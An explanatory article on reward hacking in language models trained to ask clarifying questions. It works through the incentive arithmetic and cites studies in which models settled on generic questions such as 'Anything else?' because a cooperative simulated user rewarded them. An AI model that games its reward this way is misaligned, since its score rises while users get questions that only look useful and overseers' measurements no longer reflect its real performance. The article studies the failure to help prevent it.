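# Generic safe questions: how models trained to ask questions game their reward, and whether multi-stage filters prevent it

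## What is a generic safe question, and why would anyone train a model to ask questions?

A clarifying question asks for information that a request left out. Developers train language models to ask such questions because people often leave things out, and a model that guesses at what is missing tends to get the task wrong. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number (the reward) and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This training can go wrong by producing generic safe questions, which fit almost any request and earn an acceptable reward on most of them. The standard example is "Can you provide more details?"

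### One bug report, four questions

Suppose a user of some web software files this report: "Since I added the new middleware, the build fails with exit code 1. It worked last week." (Middleware is code that handles requests on their way to the main application. An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops.) The report is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information a programmer would need to find the fault. A model that may ask before it starts work could ask any of these:

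- Can you provide more details?
- What exit code does the build return?
- What is the internal execution order of the middleware stack?
- What error message does the log show just before the build stops?

The bug report is invented, but the first three questions come from Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), who trained a model called CLARITI to ask about software bug reports. The first question is generic. The second is redundant, since the report already gives the exit code. The third is unanswerable, because the user who filed the report can't see the software's internals. Only the last is useful, because the report lacks the error message, the user can copy it from the screen, and it would probably help locate the fault.

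To sort questions like these at scale, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model rewrite complete bug reports with some of the information removed. A question counts as answerable if the complete report contains the answer and the shortened one does not. If the shortened report already has the answer, the question is redundant, and if neither version has it, the question is unanswerable. The complete report stands in for what a user knows, though real users may know more or less than they wrote down.

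The paper's labelling scheme has no separate label for generic questions. Its instructions tell the labelling model to mark a request like "provide more details" as not answerable, even though the paper also observes that generic questions are easy for users to answer. A user can always say something in reply, but the question gives no hint of which detail matters. It makes sense to treat generic questions as a separate class, because they have a different kind of fault. You can detect redundancy from one question and one report, but to see that a question is generic, you have to imagine it under other reports and notice that it would fit there just as well.

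Some questions are more generic than others, and even a fairly generic one can bring back a needed fact. After training, CLARITI responded to a report about stray spaces in PDF output with three questions, one of which asked for the relevant software versions. The labelling model marked that question answerable, and the answer was missing from the report. Yet the question would suit almost any bug report, and the paper lists broad version queries among the reusable templates that CLARITI's training was meant to suppress. People ask generic questions too. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) reproduces a classification of the clarifying questions that people post on question-and-answer websites. Its example of the "General" type is "Can you add more details to this question?", which is sometimes the right thing to ask.

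### Why a model needs training to ask

A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) fixes fewer bugs when the reports leave out information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested one on 700 bug reports. It fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the complete reports, but 23.7% when given shortened versions and no chance to ask questions.

By default, models rarely ask for missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. They then built a test set by removing details from complete queries. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the queries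 with the most detail removed, the best model asked a question 10.8% of the time, and several asked less than 4% of the time. Larger models had no consistent advantage. The researchers attribute the low rates to the later stages of training, which mostly reward direct answers and so implicitly penalize asking. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but the lack of improvement with size is consistent with it.

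The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask. Zhang and colleagues tried an instruction that encouraged questions on one of the seven models, Qwen3.5-27B. It raised the share of the vaguest queries on which the model asked a question from 2.0% to 47.2%, but it also raised the share on complete queries, where there was nothing to ask about, from 1.6% to 42.8%. On the vaguest queries, each questioning turn recovered an average of 0.38 missing pieces of information, almost the same as without the instruction (0.37). Their reward-trained version of the same model asked on 91.2% of the vaguest queries and 5.2% of the complete ones, and recovered 0.87 pieces per turn. An instruction can change how often a model asks, but learning which question to ask seems to need its own training signal. These figures come from tests with a cooperative simulated user, so they are probably an upper bound on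 what the method would achieve with people.

### How training by reward works

The model in training is known as the policy. For each input it defines a probability distribution over outputs, here over the questions it might ask about a given report. Training changes those probabilities in a loop:

1. The policy receives an underspecified request and produces several candidate questions. For CLARITI the number was eight.
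2. A second language model stands in for the person. This simulated user holds the hidden information, such as the complete bug report, and replies to each question.
3. A scoring procedure turns each question, or the exchange it led to, into a reward. Often the scorer is a third language model, the judge model, which follows written criteria.
4. An update raises the probability of the better-scoring questions and lowers that of the rest.

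Training designs differ in how they answer and score the questions. In CLARITI's training, the same judge model tried to answer each question from the complete report and then counted how many answers had substance. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate simulated user and no judge. Its reward is information gain, which is how much the user's answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal.

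For the last step, CLARITI used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each output with the others that the policy produced for the same input. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, output i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further term penalizes large departures from a frozen reference copy of the policy.

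Suppose the four questions above form one group, and the scorer gives the useful question 1, the vague one 0.5 and the other two 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly 1.5 for the useful question, 0.3 for the vague one and −0.9 for each of the others. Training therefore slightly reinforces the vague question because it scored above the group's average, even though nobody would call it good.

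### Why the reward is only a proxy

The developer wants the bug fixed without wasting the user's time on questions. In principle, the reward could depend directly on whether the bug gets fixed, by having a coding agent attempt the repair after each candidate set of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation, since each attempt can run to 30 steps of thousands of tokens (word fragments) each. The result would also show only whether the repair passed or failed, not why the questions had helped or not. They instead rewarded measurable properties of the questions, using a staged filter that gives no further reward to sets that fail an early check.

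Any such reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for an input x and an output y, and calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Training favors whatever outputs score highly, which can lead to outputs for which the proxy is a poor guide, even if the proxy and the true objective agreed well early in training. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A question-asking model has several such gaps at once. The simulated user may be more forthcoming than a person, the judge may be too lenient, and the list of scored properties may leave out something that matters.

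In the broad sense of reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adopts, a policy raises its measured score by exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measurement, without improving the intended outcome. This requires no intent to deceive. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is stricter because optimizing the proxy must lead to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that, except in trivial cases, no proxy is unhackable across all stochastic policies, meaning policies that choose their outputs with some randomness, as language models normally do.

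The choice of definition matters for vague questions. A model that asks "Can you provide more details?" may leave the user no worse off than a model that never asks, and may occasionally help. Under the strict definition, it has hacked its reward only if the true outcome got worse, which few experiments measure. Reward hacking is easier to show under the broad definition, because the model's score rose without any improvement in its ability to work out what is missing from a particular report.

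### What "safe" means here

A question is "safe" here if it rarely scores badly on any input, whereas in AI the word usually suggests the absence of harmful content. A specific question can be redundant or irrelevant, a risk that a vague one avoids. For example, asking which version of Python the user runs will score nothing if the user's report already states the version or if the software isn't written in Python.

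The word "safe" has a history in chatbot research. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) described models that answered nearly everything with "safe" replies like "I don't know". *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) explained that such a reply is likely to be plausible given the input but adds nothing to the conversation. Those chatbots learned by imitating recorded dialogue, so a safe reply was a probable one. When a model is trained on rewards, a safe output is one that reliably scores acceptably, even if it is uncommon in human conversation.

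Qi, Zhang and Manning (2020) anticipated this problem in *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*, which describes an early model trained with rewards to ask questions. Their main reward measured how much new information the answer revealed, and they noted that "What else?" almost always reveals some. They therefore added a second reward for questions specific to the conversation. Deng and colleagues write that without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty, models default to "generic, safe questions". Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that models often find "safe" questions that earn high rewards across different inputs.

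### Measuring genericness

*Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* (2021) defines a question's specificity by the size of the range of contexts it applies to: the fewer contexts it could belong to, the more specific it is. Information theory gives this a number. Let X be the input, for instance a bug report drawn at random, and Q the question that the policy asks about it. The mutual information I(X;Q) measures how much the question reveals about which input prompted it:

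I(X;Q) = H(Q) − H(Q|X).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question before anyone sees the report, and H(Q|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the policy asks generic questions, the difference between the two, I(X;Q), is low.

Suppose the policy receives one of four equally likely reports: a failed build, a login page that times out, a garbled PDF or a slow search. If it always asks "Can you provide more details?", the question is certain even before the report is known, so H(Q) and H(Q|X) are both 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits. If it asks a different question about each report, each question has probability 1/4 before the report is known, so H(Q) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the report is known, the question is certain, so H(Q|X) = 0 and I(X;Q) = 2 bits. This is the maximum, because identifying one of four equally likely reports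 takes exactly 2 bits.

A model's questions can vary without depending on the report, so judging the model by their variety can mislead. Suppose the policy has four wordings of the vague question ("Could you elaborate?", "Can you tell me more?" and so on) and picks one uniformly at random, whatever the report says. H(Q) is 2 bits again, but knowing the report doesn't help to predict the wording, so H(Q|X) is also 2 bits and the mutual information is back to 0.

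| What the policy asks | H(Q) | Entropy left once the report is known | I(X;Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague question for all four reports | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A different question for each report | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four wordings of one vague question, picked at random | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| A different question for each report, each in four random wordings | 4 | 2 | 2 bits |

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to define template collapse, in which a model's text still varies for each input but no longer depends on the input. The paper studies the reasoning that models write before acting, not questions to users, but the same arithmetic applies to questions. Its test for collapse also applies, and checks whether a text is more probable given the input that produced it than given the other inputs in the batch. With 64 inputs, a fully collapsed model passes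 this test only at the chance rate of 1.56%.

High mutual information does not guarantee good questions. If the policy asked the login question about the PDF and the PDF question about the login page, I(X;Q) would still be 2 bits. Redundant and unanswerable questions can also score the full 2 bits, as long as they differ from report to report. If Q is the exact wording, even a generic question can count as specific. "Can you provide more details about the login page?" mentions the subject of its report but requests nothing in particular. Q should therefore stand for the information requested, and deciding when two wordings request the same information takes judgment.

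I(X;Q) also differs from the information gain that Deng and colleagues use as a reward. Their measure relates the answer to the user's goal, whereas I(X;Q) relates the question to the input. A policy that asks only "Anything else?" has an I(X;Q) of zero, but the exchange still has a high information gain if the user responds by volunteering the missing detail.

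## Why does training on rewards push a model toward vague questions?

If a simulated user supplies missing details whenever a model asks "Anything else?", the model can get more reward by asking that than by working out what a particular report lacks. Whether the generic question gets more reward depends mainly on two probabilities.

### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that a specific question asks about a detail that the request left out and the user can supply. Let g be the probability that a vague question leads the simulated user to volunteer such a detail. If the reward is 1 for recovering a detail and 0 otherwise, the average reward is p for the specific question and g for the vague one. The vague question therefore gets a higher average reward when g is greater than p.

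If p = 0.4 and g = 0.9, the vague question earns more than twice as much reward as the specific one, so a model that maximizes its reward will ask the vague question every time. If the simulated user volunteers nothing, then g = 0, and the vague question earns nothing while the specific one still earns 0.4. The model and the bug reports are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much the simulated user volunteers.

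The value for p is fairly realistic. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared several models on shortened bug reports, 34% to 39% of the questions asked for information in the complete report. The value for g is an assumption, but a high value is plausible for a simulated user told to be cooperative. Deng and colleagues found that their simulated user treated a question like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its hidden goal, and their model soon asked little else. They switched to a stricter simulated user for training, which amounts to lowering g.

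A volunteered detail may be worth less than a targeted one, since the user picks it without knowing what the model needs. If a targeted detail earns s and a volunteered one earns v, the two kinds of question break even when gv = ps. With the numbers above, the vague question still has the higher expected reward as long as v is more than about 44% of s. Partial credit also favors vague questions. If a scorer gives every vague question 0.5, asking one is a better choice than asking a specific question that earns 1 with probability 0.4.

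Training can also raise p, because a model that reads reports more carefully will guess more often which details are missing. The developer wants this improvement, but it takes many updates, whereas a vague question gets a reward of 0.9 from the first step. Specific questions would get a higher average reward only if the model guessed right more than nine times in ten.

### Eight questions in one group

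GRPO compares each question's reward with those of the other questions sampled for the same report, so the advantages show which questions training favors. Suppose the policy samples two vague questions and six specific ones for one report. With p = 0.4, two or three of the specific questions will typically hit, so we assume that two hit and four miss. The table gives the rewards and advantages for a cooperative simulated user, who gives useful answers to both vague questions, and for a strict one, who answers neither.

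| Questions | Reward, cooperative user | Advantage of each | Reward, strict user | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 vague | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 specific, hit | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 specific, miss | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the cooperative user, the good specific questions gain as much as the vague ones. But four specific questions fail, so the specific questions total −2 and the vague ones +2. With the strict user, the totals are about +1.15 for the specific questions and −1.15 for the vague ones.

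This is one typical draw. Over all possible draws of the rewards with p = 0.4 and g = 0.9, the average advantage in such a group is about +0.79 for each vague question and about −0.26 for each specific question.

### Why the vague question's gains add up

Specific questions change from report to report, but the same vague question recurs. CLARITI's reinforcement learning used 1,000 training instances. If each of 1,000 groups contained two copies of the vague question, at an average advantage of 0.79, the question would gain a total advantage of nearly 1,600 in one pass (ignoring shifts in the mixture during training). A question about the exact order in which one project loads its plugins might suit only one report. In a group of eight, an output's advantage is at most √7, or about 2.65, which it gets when it alone succeeds. The plugin question can therefore gain at most 2.65 each time it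 is sampled for that report, and for other reports it is never sampled or scores nothing.

The contrast is less stark in a real network, because an update on one report changes the model's behavior on others. Rewarding "What error message does the log show?" on one report makes similar questions more likely on similar reports. This is how a model could learn to ask good questions, but it's also how templates of intermediate generality arise. Requests for the software version and generic requests for reproduction steps, both templates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues list, suit a large share of bug reports, so a large share of updates reinforce them.

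Once the model asks the vague question almost every time, the group comparison does little to change that. If all eight samples are vague, then with g = 0.9 there is a 43% chance that all eight earn the reward, which makes every advantage zero. Otherwise, the update favors some copies of the vague question over others by chance. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, explain more generally that when the outcomes in a group are nearly indistinguishable, the advantages approach zero and learning stagnates. They add that if every sampled attempt is degenerate, their own information-based reward can't recover the missing structure either.

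Making the simulated user strict at this late stage would help only slowly. If the policy asks a vague question 99% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight contain a specific question, and with p = 0.4 only about 3% contain one that hits. Those few groups would push the policy strongly toward specific questions, but the rest would contribute almost nothing, because advantages are zero when all eight questions earn the same reward, whether it is 0 or 1.

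### Templates left by earlier training

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to ask questions by imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning. Vijayvargiya and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 3,000 shortened reports paired with suitable questions. Afterward, it often asked about details already in the report, and it used generic question templates instead of adapting to the report.

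A simple model shows why this starting point matters. Let w be the probability that the policy asks a vague question, controlled by a single parameter θ through w = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is

J = wg + (1 − w)p,

and its slope with respect to θ is

dJ/dθ = w(1 − w)(g − p).

The last factor sets the direction of the drift, which again depends only on whether g exceeds p, and w(1 − w) sets its speed. If the model starts out asking vague questions 2% of the time, w(1 − w) is about 0.02. At 25% it is about 0.19, so the drift toward vagueness is nearly ten times as fast. Reinforcement learning can only amplify what the policy already samples, and when fine-tuning leaves templates behind, the policy already samples many vague questions.

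The penalty for departing from the reference copy offers little protection here. If the reference is the fine-tuned model, the penalty preserves that model's templates too.

### Judges that score the wording

Some training designs have a judge model score the question itself instead of rewarding what the user's answer contains. Deng and colleagues argue that human and model judges tend to favor fluent text over informative text. A question like "Could you tell me a little more about what you're trying to achieve?" is polite, grammatical and relevant to nearly any request, so it gives a judge less to object to than a specific question does.

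They tested a judge as a replacement for their information-gain reward. They told it to rank the candidate questions by "quality and relevance" and score each from 0 to 10. Its prompt contained the dialogue and the questions but no answers from the user, so it could not check whether a question recovered any information. They measured how often an agent completed customer-service tasks with help from each questioner. On retail tasks, the kind used in training, the agent succeeded 18.3% of the time with either questioner. On airline tasks, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with the judge-trained questioner, 17.3% with the one trained on information gain, and 14.3% with no questioner.

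There were only 50 airline tasks, and the comparison doesn't show whether the judge-trained model's questions were vague. It does suggest that high scores for wording don't guarantee useful questions. A judge that can see the hidden information, as in CLARITI's training, can better assess usefulness, though it may still give too high a score to a question that would fit many reports.

### Why specific questions miss

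Vague questions are more attractive when p is low, and p may be low because language models seem to have trouble working out what a text lacks. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can detect omitted information and found that they performed poorly, especially when there were fewer omissions. They did substantially better when placeholders marked the missing content. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its input to one another, has nothing to act on at a gap.

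*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a related pattern in the checking of AI-written clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Some of that difference may come from false alarms among the suspected omissions. According to the paper, the rates differ because a wrong dose can be quoted and an omission can't. Placeholders don't help an evaluator either, it adds, because knowing where to put one requires already having found the omission. For the same reason, they wouldn't help a model decide what to ask.

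Specific questions are harder for a model to ask than vague ones. To ask for a missing error message, the model has to notice that it is missing, judge that it matters and guess that the user has it. "Can you provide more details?" requires none of these steps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the properties they rewarded. A model can check whether a question is redundant by reading the report, but to predict whether a question is answerable, it has to infer what lies outside the report. Answerability improved more slowly in their training.

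The number of things one could ask about matters too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about how a user would like an answer presented, such as with humor or with formal definitions. The system chose among 15 such criteria per task, while the average user cared about two to four. A question picked at random would therefore have a 0.13 to 0.27 chance of asking about something the user cared about, well below the 0.4 assumed above.

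### Template collapse and weak reward signals

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the loss of input dependence: outputs can drift toward templates even if the reward doesn't favor templates, because the reward signal is too weak to prevent this. They studied models' written reasoning, or reasoning traces, in tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, grid navigation and arithmetic, mostly using a model with 3 billion parameters.

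Their retrieval test estimates mutual information by checking whether a trace can be matched to its own input. The chance rate is 1 divided by the number of inputs, or 1.56% for 64 inputs but 12.5% in their main experiments, which use batches of 8 inputs with 16 traces each. A second, continuous estimate takes the trace's log-probability under the right input and subtracts its log-probability under the average of all the inputs. This estimate approaches zero as the traces collapse into templates.

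Without any countermeasure, the retrieval score fell well before the success rate did, while the variety of traces for each input stayed high. Across training runs, the best version of the estimate had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with task success. The entropy measures that developers usually watch had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly lower success.

The explanation starts from the two parts of each update. One part comes from the reward. The other comes from regularization, terms that keep training stable whatever the reward is: a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a bonus for varied output. For an input x, the reward part is the average of the advantage A times the gradient of the output's log-probability. If A is the reward minus its mean for that input, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

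‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E‖∇ log π‖².

When all the outputs for an input earn nearly the same reward, the reward variance is close to zero, so the reward part of the update has to be small. The regularization part doesn't contain the reward, so it stays the same size and dominates the update. Wang and colleagues argue that it pushes every trace the same way regardless of the input, which gradually erases the differences between traces for different inputs.

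Their measurements fit the first half of this argument well. When they sorted inputs by reward variance, the reward part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization part stayed flat. They also trained four models on the box-pushing puzzle, each using only one quarter of the inputs at every step, ranked by reward variance. The models trained on the two highest-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, and the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The mutual-information score fell from 0.95 in the top quarter to 0.73 in the bottom quarter.

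To address this, their filter ranks the inputs by reward variance at each step and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a set share (usually 90%) of the total variance. The model updates only on those inputs. In one comparison on the puzzle, the filter kept an average of 3.2 inputs out of 8 and raised success from 12.9% to 23.6%. With GRPO, the average gain over four tasks was 3.7 percentage points, although success on the grid-navigation task fell by 3.0 points.

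The second half of the argument, that regularization erases the input dependence, has weaker support. If regularization were the main cause, reducing it should help a good deal, but varying the strength of both regularization terms changed the entropy much more than the mutual information. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also seems an unlikely cause, because the reference model's outputs depend on the input, and the paper proves that staying close to the reference keeps mutual information close to its original level. The variety bonus is a more likely cause, since it can make outputs for the same input more varied without increasing the differences between outputs for different inputs.

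GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so low variance doesn't shrink the reward part of the update unless the rewards are practically identical. If seven questions score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. When scores are this close, noise such as a judge's small inconsistencies affects the update at full strength. Wang and colleagues derive this amplification in an appendix.

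### How far the account carries over to questions

In *RAGEN-2*, the reward depends mostly on the action, so a templated reasoning trace doesn't lower the reward as long as the action that follows is right. But when a model asks a user a question, the question is itself the action, so the reward depends on it directly. Vague questions can therefore spread because they get higher rewards, even when the reward signal is strong.

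The two explanations imply different remedies. In the earlier group of eight with the cooperative user, four questions earned 1 and four earned 0, so the reward variance was 0.25, the highest possible for rewards of 0 and 1. A filter that favors high-variance inputs would keep this group, and training on it pushes the model toward vague questions. Such a filter should help when specific questions earn more than vague ones but the difference is hard to detect. When g exceeds p, it would probably speed up the collapse. Nobody appears to have tested this on clarifying questions.

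The weak-signal account fits better once nearly every sample is vague and the rewards in a group hardly differ. It could explain why a model fails to recover, even if it doesn't explain how its questions became vague. The retrieval test carries over more easily because it needs only the policy's own probabilities, but it would miss generic questions that repeat a few words from their report.

Bose and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they used GRPO to train a model that asks questions. The model chose five criteria to ask each simulated user about, and its reward depended on how well the final answer suited that user. They measured adaptivity, which is how often the next question differs when two users give different answers to the same question. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's adaptivity was 0%, meaning it asked every user the same questions.

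Training removed the model's adaptivity only on the mathematics problems, where it had been 29.1%. On the other three sets of tasks, adaptivity stayed about the same, at between 21% and 28% after training. The reward rose on all four sets. On a scale where 0 means no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 means complete knowledge, the score on the mathematics problems went from 29.1 to 76.2. But assuming that every user had average preferences, and asking nothing, scored 74.3 on those problems and beat the trained model on the other three sets.

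In this experiment, the model had to name a criterion in every question and the simulated users answered minimally, so no catch-all question was available and g was effectively zero. On one medical task, the model still asked the same three opening questions of eight users with entirely different preferences. In each conversation, the user replied to four of the five questions that they had no strong preference. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the single reward at the end of the conversation, which doesn't show which questions were informative. This is a kind of weak signal, but they didn't measure reward variance or the effect of regularization, so the result doesn't confirm the mechanism in *RAGEN-2*.

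It does suggest that the incentive calculation is a special case of something broader. Let r(q, x) be the reward for asking question q about input x. A policy that ignores its input can earn at most

max_q E_x[r(q, x)],

the average reward of the best single question. A policy that reads its input perfectly can earn

E_x[max_q r(q, x)],

which is never less and is usually more. The first policy is much easier to learn, since every training example contributes to the estimate of which question does best on average. The second requires the model to tell inputs apart and to know what each one lacks. With a cooperative simulated user the best single question is "Anything else?". Making the user strict lowers the reward for that question, but some other question then becomes the best one to ask everybody.

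## Where has this failure been observed?

An appendix by Deng and colleagues gives the clearest report of a model settling on vague questions. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. In preliminary runs, the simulated user followed the standard instructions for τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Under these instructions, the user reveals information gradually, so it answered each vague question with the next piece of its goal. The model quickly converged on repeating such questions, which earned high rewards.

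The reward did penalize some useless questions. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange sneakers. A question about the payment method drew out a gift card number and scored 0.65, while a question asking the customer to confirm the exchange drew out nothing new and scored −0.05. But the reward depends on what the answer contains, so if a cooperative user had replied to "Anything else?" with the same gift card number, that question would probably have scored about as high.

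This is good evidence that the failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. Deng and colleagues don't give the number of runs, the share of questions that were vague or the point in training at which the model converged. Their published reward curve comes from later training with a stricter simulated user. They also write that the vague policy failed in more complex scenarios, but they give no success rate. Their final tests went back to the cooperative user, with whom "Anything else?" might have worked fairly well. Without a success rate, it is unclear whether the model hacked its reward in the strict sense, which requires a worse true outcome.

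The closest result to this failure with a measured rate comes from Bose and colleagues, whose model stopped adapting on mathematics problems but did not become vague.

Feedback from users can also push a model toward stock phrases. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chat models trained partly to attract "love" reactions. They said "bye" more often, and in one example a model said goodbye on every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a "love" reaction. The models also asked about half as many closing questions like "How can I help you further?" This shows that the same kind of training can make generic questions rarer if the reward favors something else, although these weren't clarifying questions.

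### An early warning

In 2020, Qi and colleagues described this risk for a model that played a student questioning a teacher about a text only the teacher could read. The main reward was higher when the teacher's answer used words that hadn't appeared in earlier answers. They called it an "exploitable flaw" that this reward doesn't discourage questions like "What else do you know?", and they noticed that the crowd workers who wrote the original conversations used the same strategy. They report no run that used this reward without an added reward for specificity, so this was a warning about what could happen with the main reward alone.

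The model trained by Qi and colleagues still asked overly generic questions. Two doctoral students compared its questions with human-written ones at 200 points in the conversations. They judged the model's question less specific in 55.75% of comparisons and more specific in 15.25%. The researchers attribute the model's lower overall quality largely to generic questions and to lapses of common sense, such as "What did he do after his death?"

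The model's questions averaged 0.752 on the automatic informativeness score and the human-written ones averaged 0.635, although the students more often judged the human questions to be more informative. The human questions scored lower partly because the text did not answer about 16% of them.

Reward training doesn't seem to have caused the generic questions here. The students judged the reward-trained model's questions more specific than those of a version trained only to imitate human questions in 25.5% of comparisons, and less specific in 18%.

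### Faults left by imitation

CLARITI's developers also saw generic questions before any reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model produced redundant questions and templates, so rewards can't have caused them.

The redundant questions are better documented than the templates. The first stage of CLARITI's reward rejects a set of questions if more than half of them ask for facts already in the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that most sets failed this test early in reinforcement learning. They give no comparable figure for the templates.

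The fine-tuned model's questions helped the coding agent little. The model asked an average of 1.5 questions per report. With the answers, the agent fixed 24.2% of the bugs, compared with 22.4% when nobody asked anything, a difference of four or five bugs across 250 reports. The agent fixed 41.6% when given the complete reports. These results don't separate the harm done by templates from the effects of redundancy or of asking so few questions.

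The way the developers made the training examples may have encouraged template questions. They had another language model turn each gap in a shortened report into a question, then discarded questions that named anything mentioned only in the complete report, such as a function cut from the shortened version. This was sensible, because a model given only the shortened report could only guess such names. But it also removed some of the most specific questions and left those that someone could write without knowing what was missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test whether this made the model's questions more generic.

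They also write that reinforcement learning itself converges on templates unless the reward penalizes similar questions. They report no run without that penalty, so it's hard to tell how much of this they observed and how much they inferred.

Imitation can also produce models that ask no clarifying questions, rather than template ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two models on example dialogues that included clarifying questions, then tested them on questions about financial tables. Some of the test questions were ambiguous because, for instance, a table listed figures for two years and the user hadn't said which year they meant. Neither model asked for clarification on any of them.

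### Models without special training

Most language models in use have not been trained specifically to ask clarifying questions. The best figures on how often they ask come from VagueBench, the test set of vague queries by Zhang and colleagues. Each of its 250 test queries has two vague versions. One obscures what the user wants done but keeps the details, and the other removes details as well. The table shows how often each model's first response was a question, and how many missing pieces of information its questions recovered per turn.

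| Model | Asked, goal obscured | Recovered per turn | Asked, details removed too | Recovered per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 0.06 | 10.8% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.08 | 8.4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 0.00 | 3.6% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.00 | 1.6% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 0.08 | 2.0% | 0.37 |
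| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 0.02 | 3.6% | 0.35 |

Not asking at all is therefore much more common than asking generic questions. Even if every one of these questions had been generic, they would have made up at most 10.8% of any model's responses, while direct answers made up at least 89.2%. Zhang and colleagues found similar behavior on AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions, many of which have more than one valid reading. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions, and GLM-5 on 0.9%.

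The recovery figures are less informative because the models asked so rarely. Gemini's 0.80 comes from nine queries and Llama's 0.23 from three. Claude asked about 22 of the queries with an obscured goal and recovered almost nothing. Those queries had less to recover, since they hid only the goal, but most of the questions still missed it. VagueBench's simulated user reveals a detail only when a question matches it. Vague questions and precise questions about the wrong thing therefore both recover nothing, and the figures can't distinguish between them.

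How often a model asks questions also depends heavily on its instructions. Deng and colleagues gave five untrained models a prompt that asked them only to decide whether the customer-service agent needed to ask something. The models averaged 2.7 to 5.1 questions per task. The agent completed 11.9% of tasks with help from the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters, and 15.4% without help. Extra questions can evidently do harm, though Deng and colleagues don't report how many of these were vague.

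Li and colleagues write that prompted models either ask about every query or ask vague questions that fail to recover the missing information. They don't report how often the questions were vague, but their results support the broader point that prompted models are poor at choosing when to ask. On the financial questions, a model prompted to decide at each step whether to ask or answer asked for clarification more often on clear queries (41.0%) than on ambiguous ones (32.9%).

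Another prompt made the model ask a clarifying question from a fixed template before every answer. On the financial queries, the accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when the model asked nothing. Only 16% of those queries were ambiguous, so most of the clarifying questions were unnecessary. On another set, where 79% of the queries were ambiguous, the share of exactly correct answers rose only slightly, from 5.8% to 7.6%.

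### Examples of vague questions from untrained models

The evidence that off-the-shelf models ask vague questions consists mostly of examples. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* that these models fall back on generic queries or ask narrowly about what the user has already said. They illustrate this with one task, planning mathematics lessons for seven-year-olds. The prompt included the curriculum and an assessment of what the children already knew. GPT-4o asked what learning outcomes the user wanted by the end of the plan, a question that would suit almost any lesson plan. The other model, o3-mini, asked which mathematics topics to cover and suggested addition and subtraction, which was largely redundant because the curriculum already listed both. The paper doesn't count how often models ask either kind of question.

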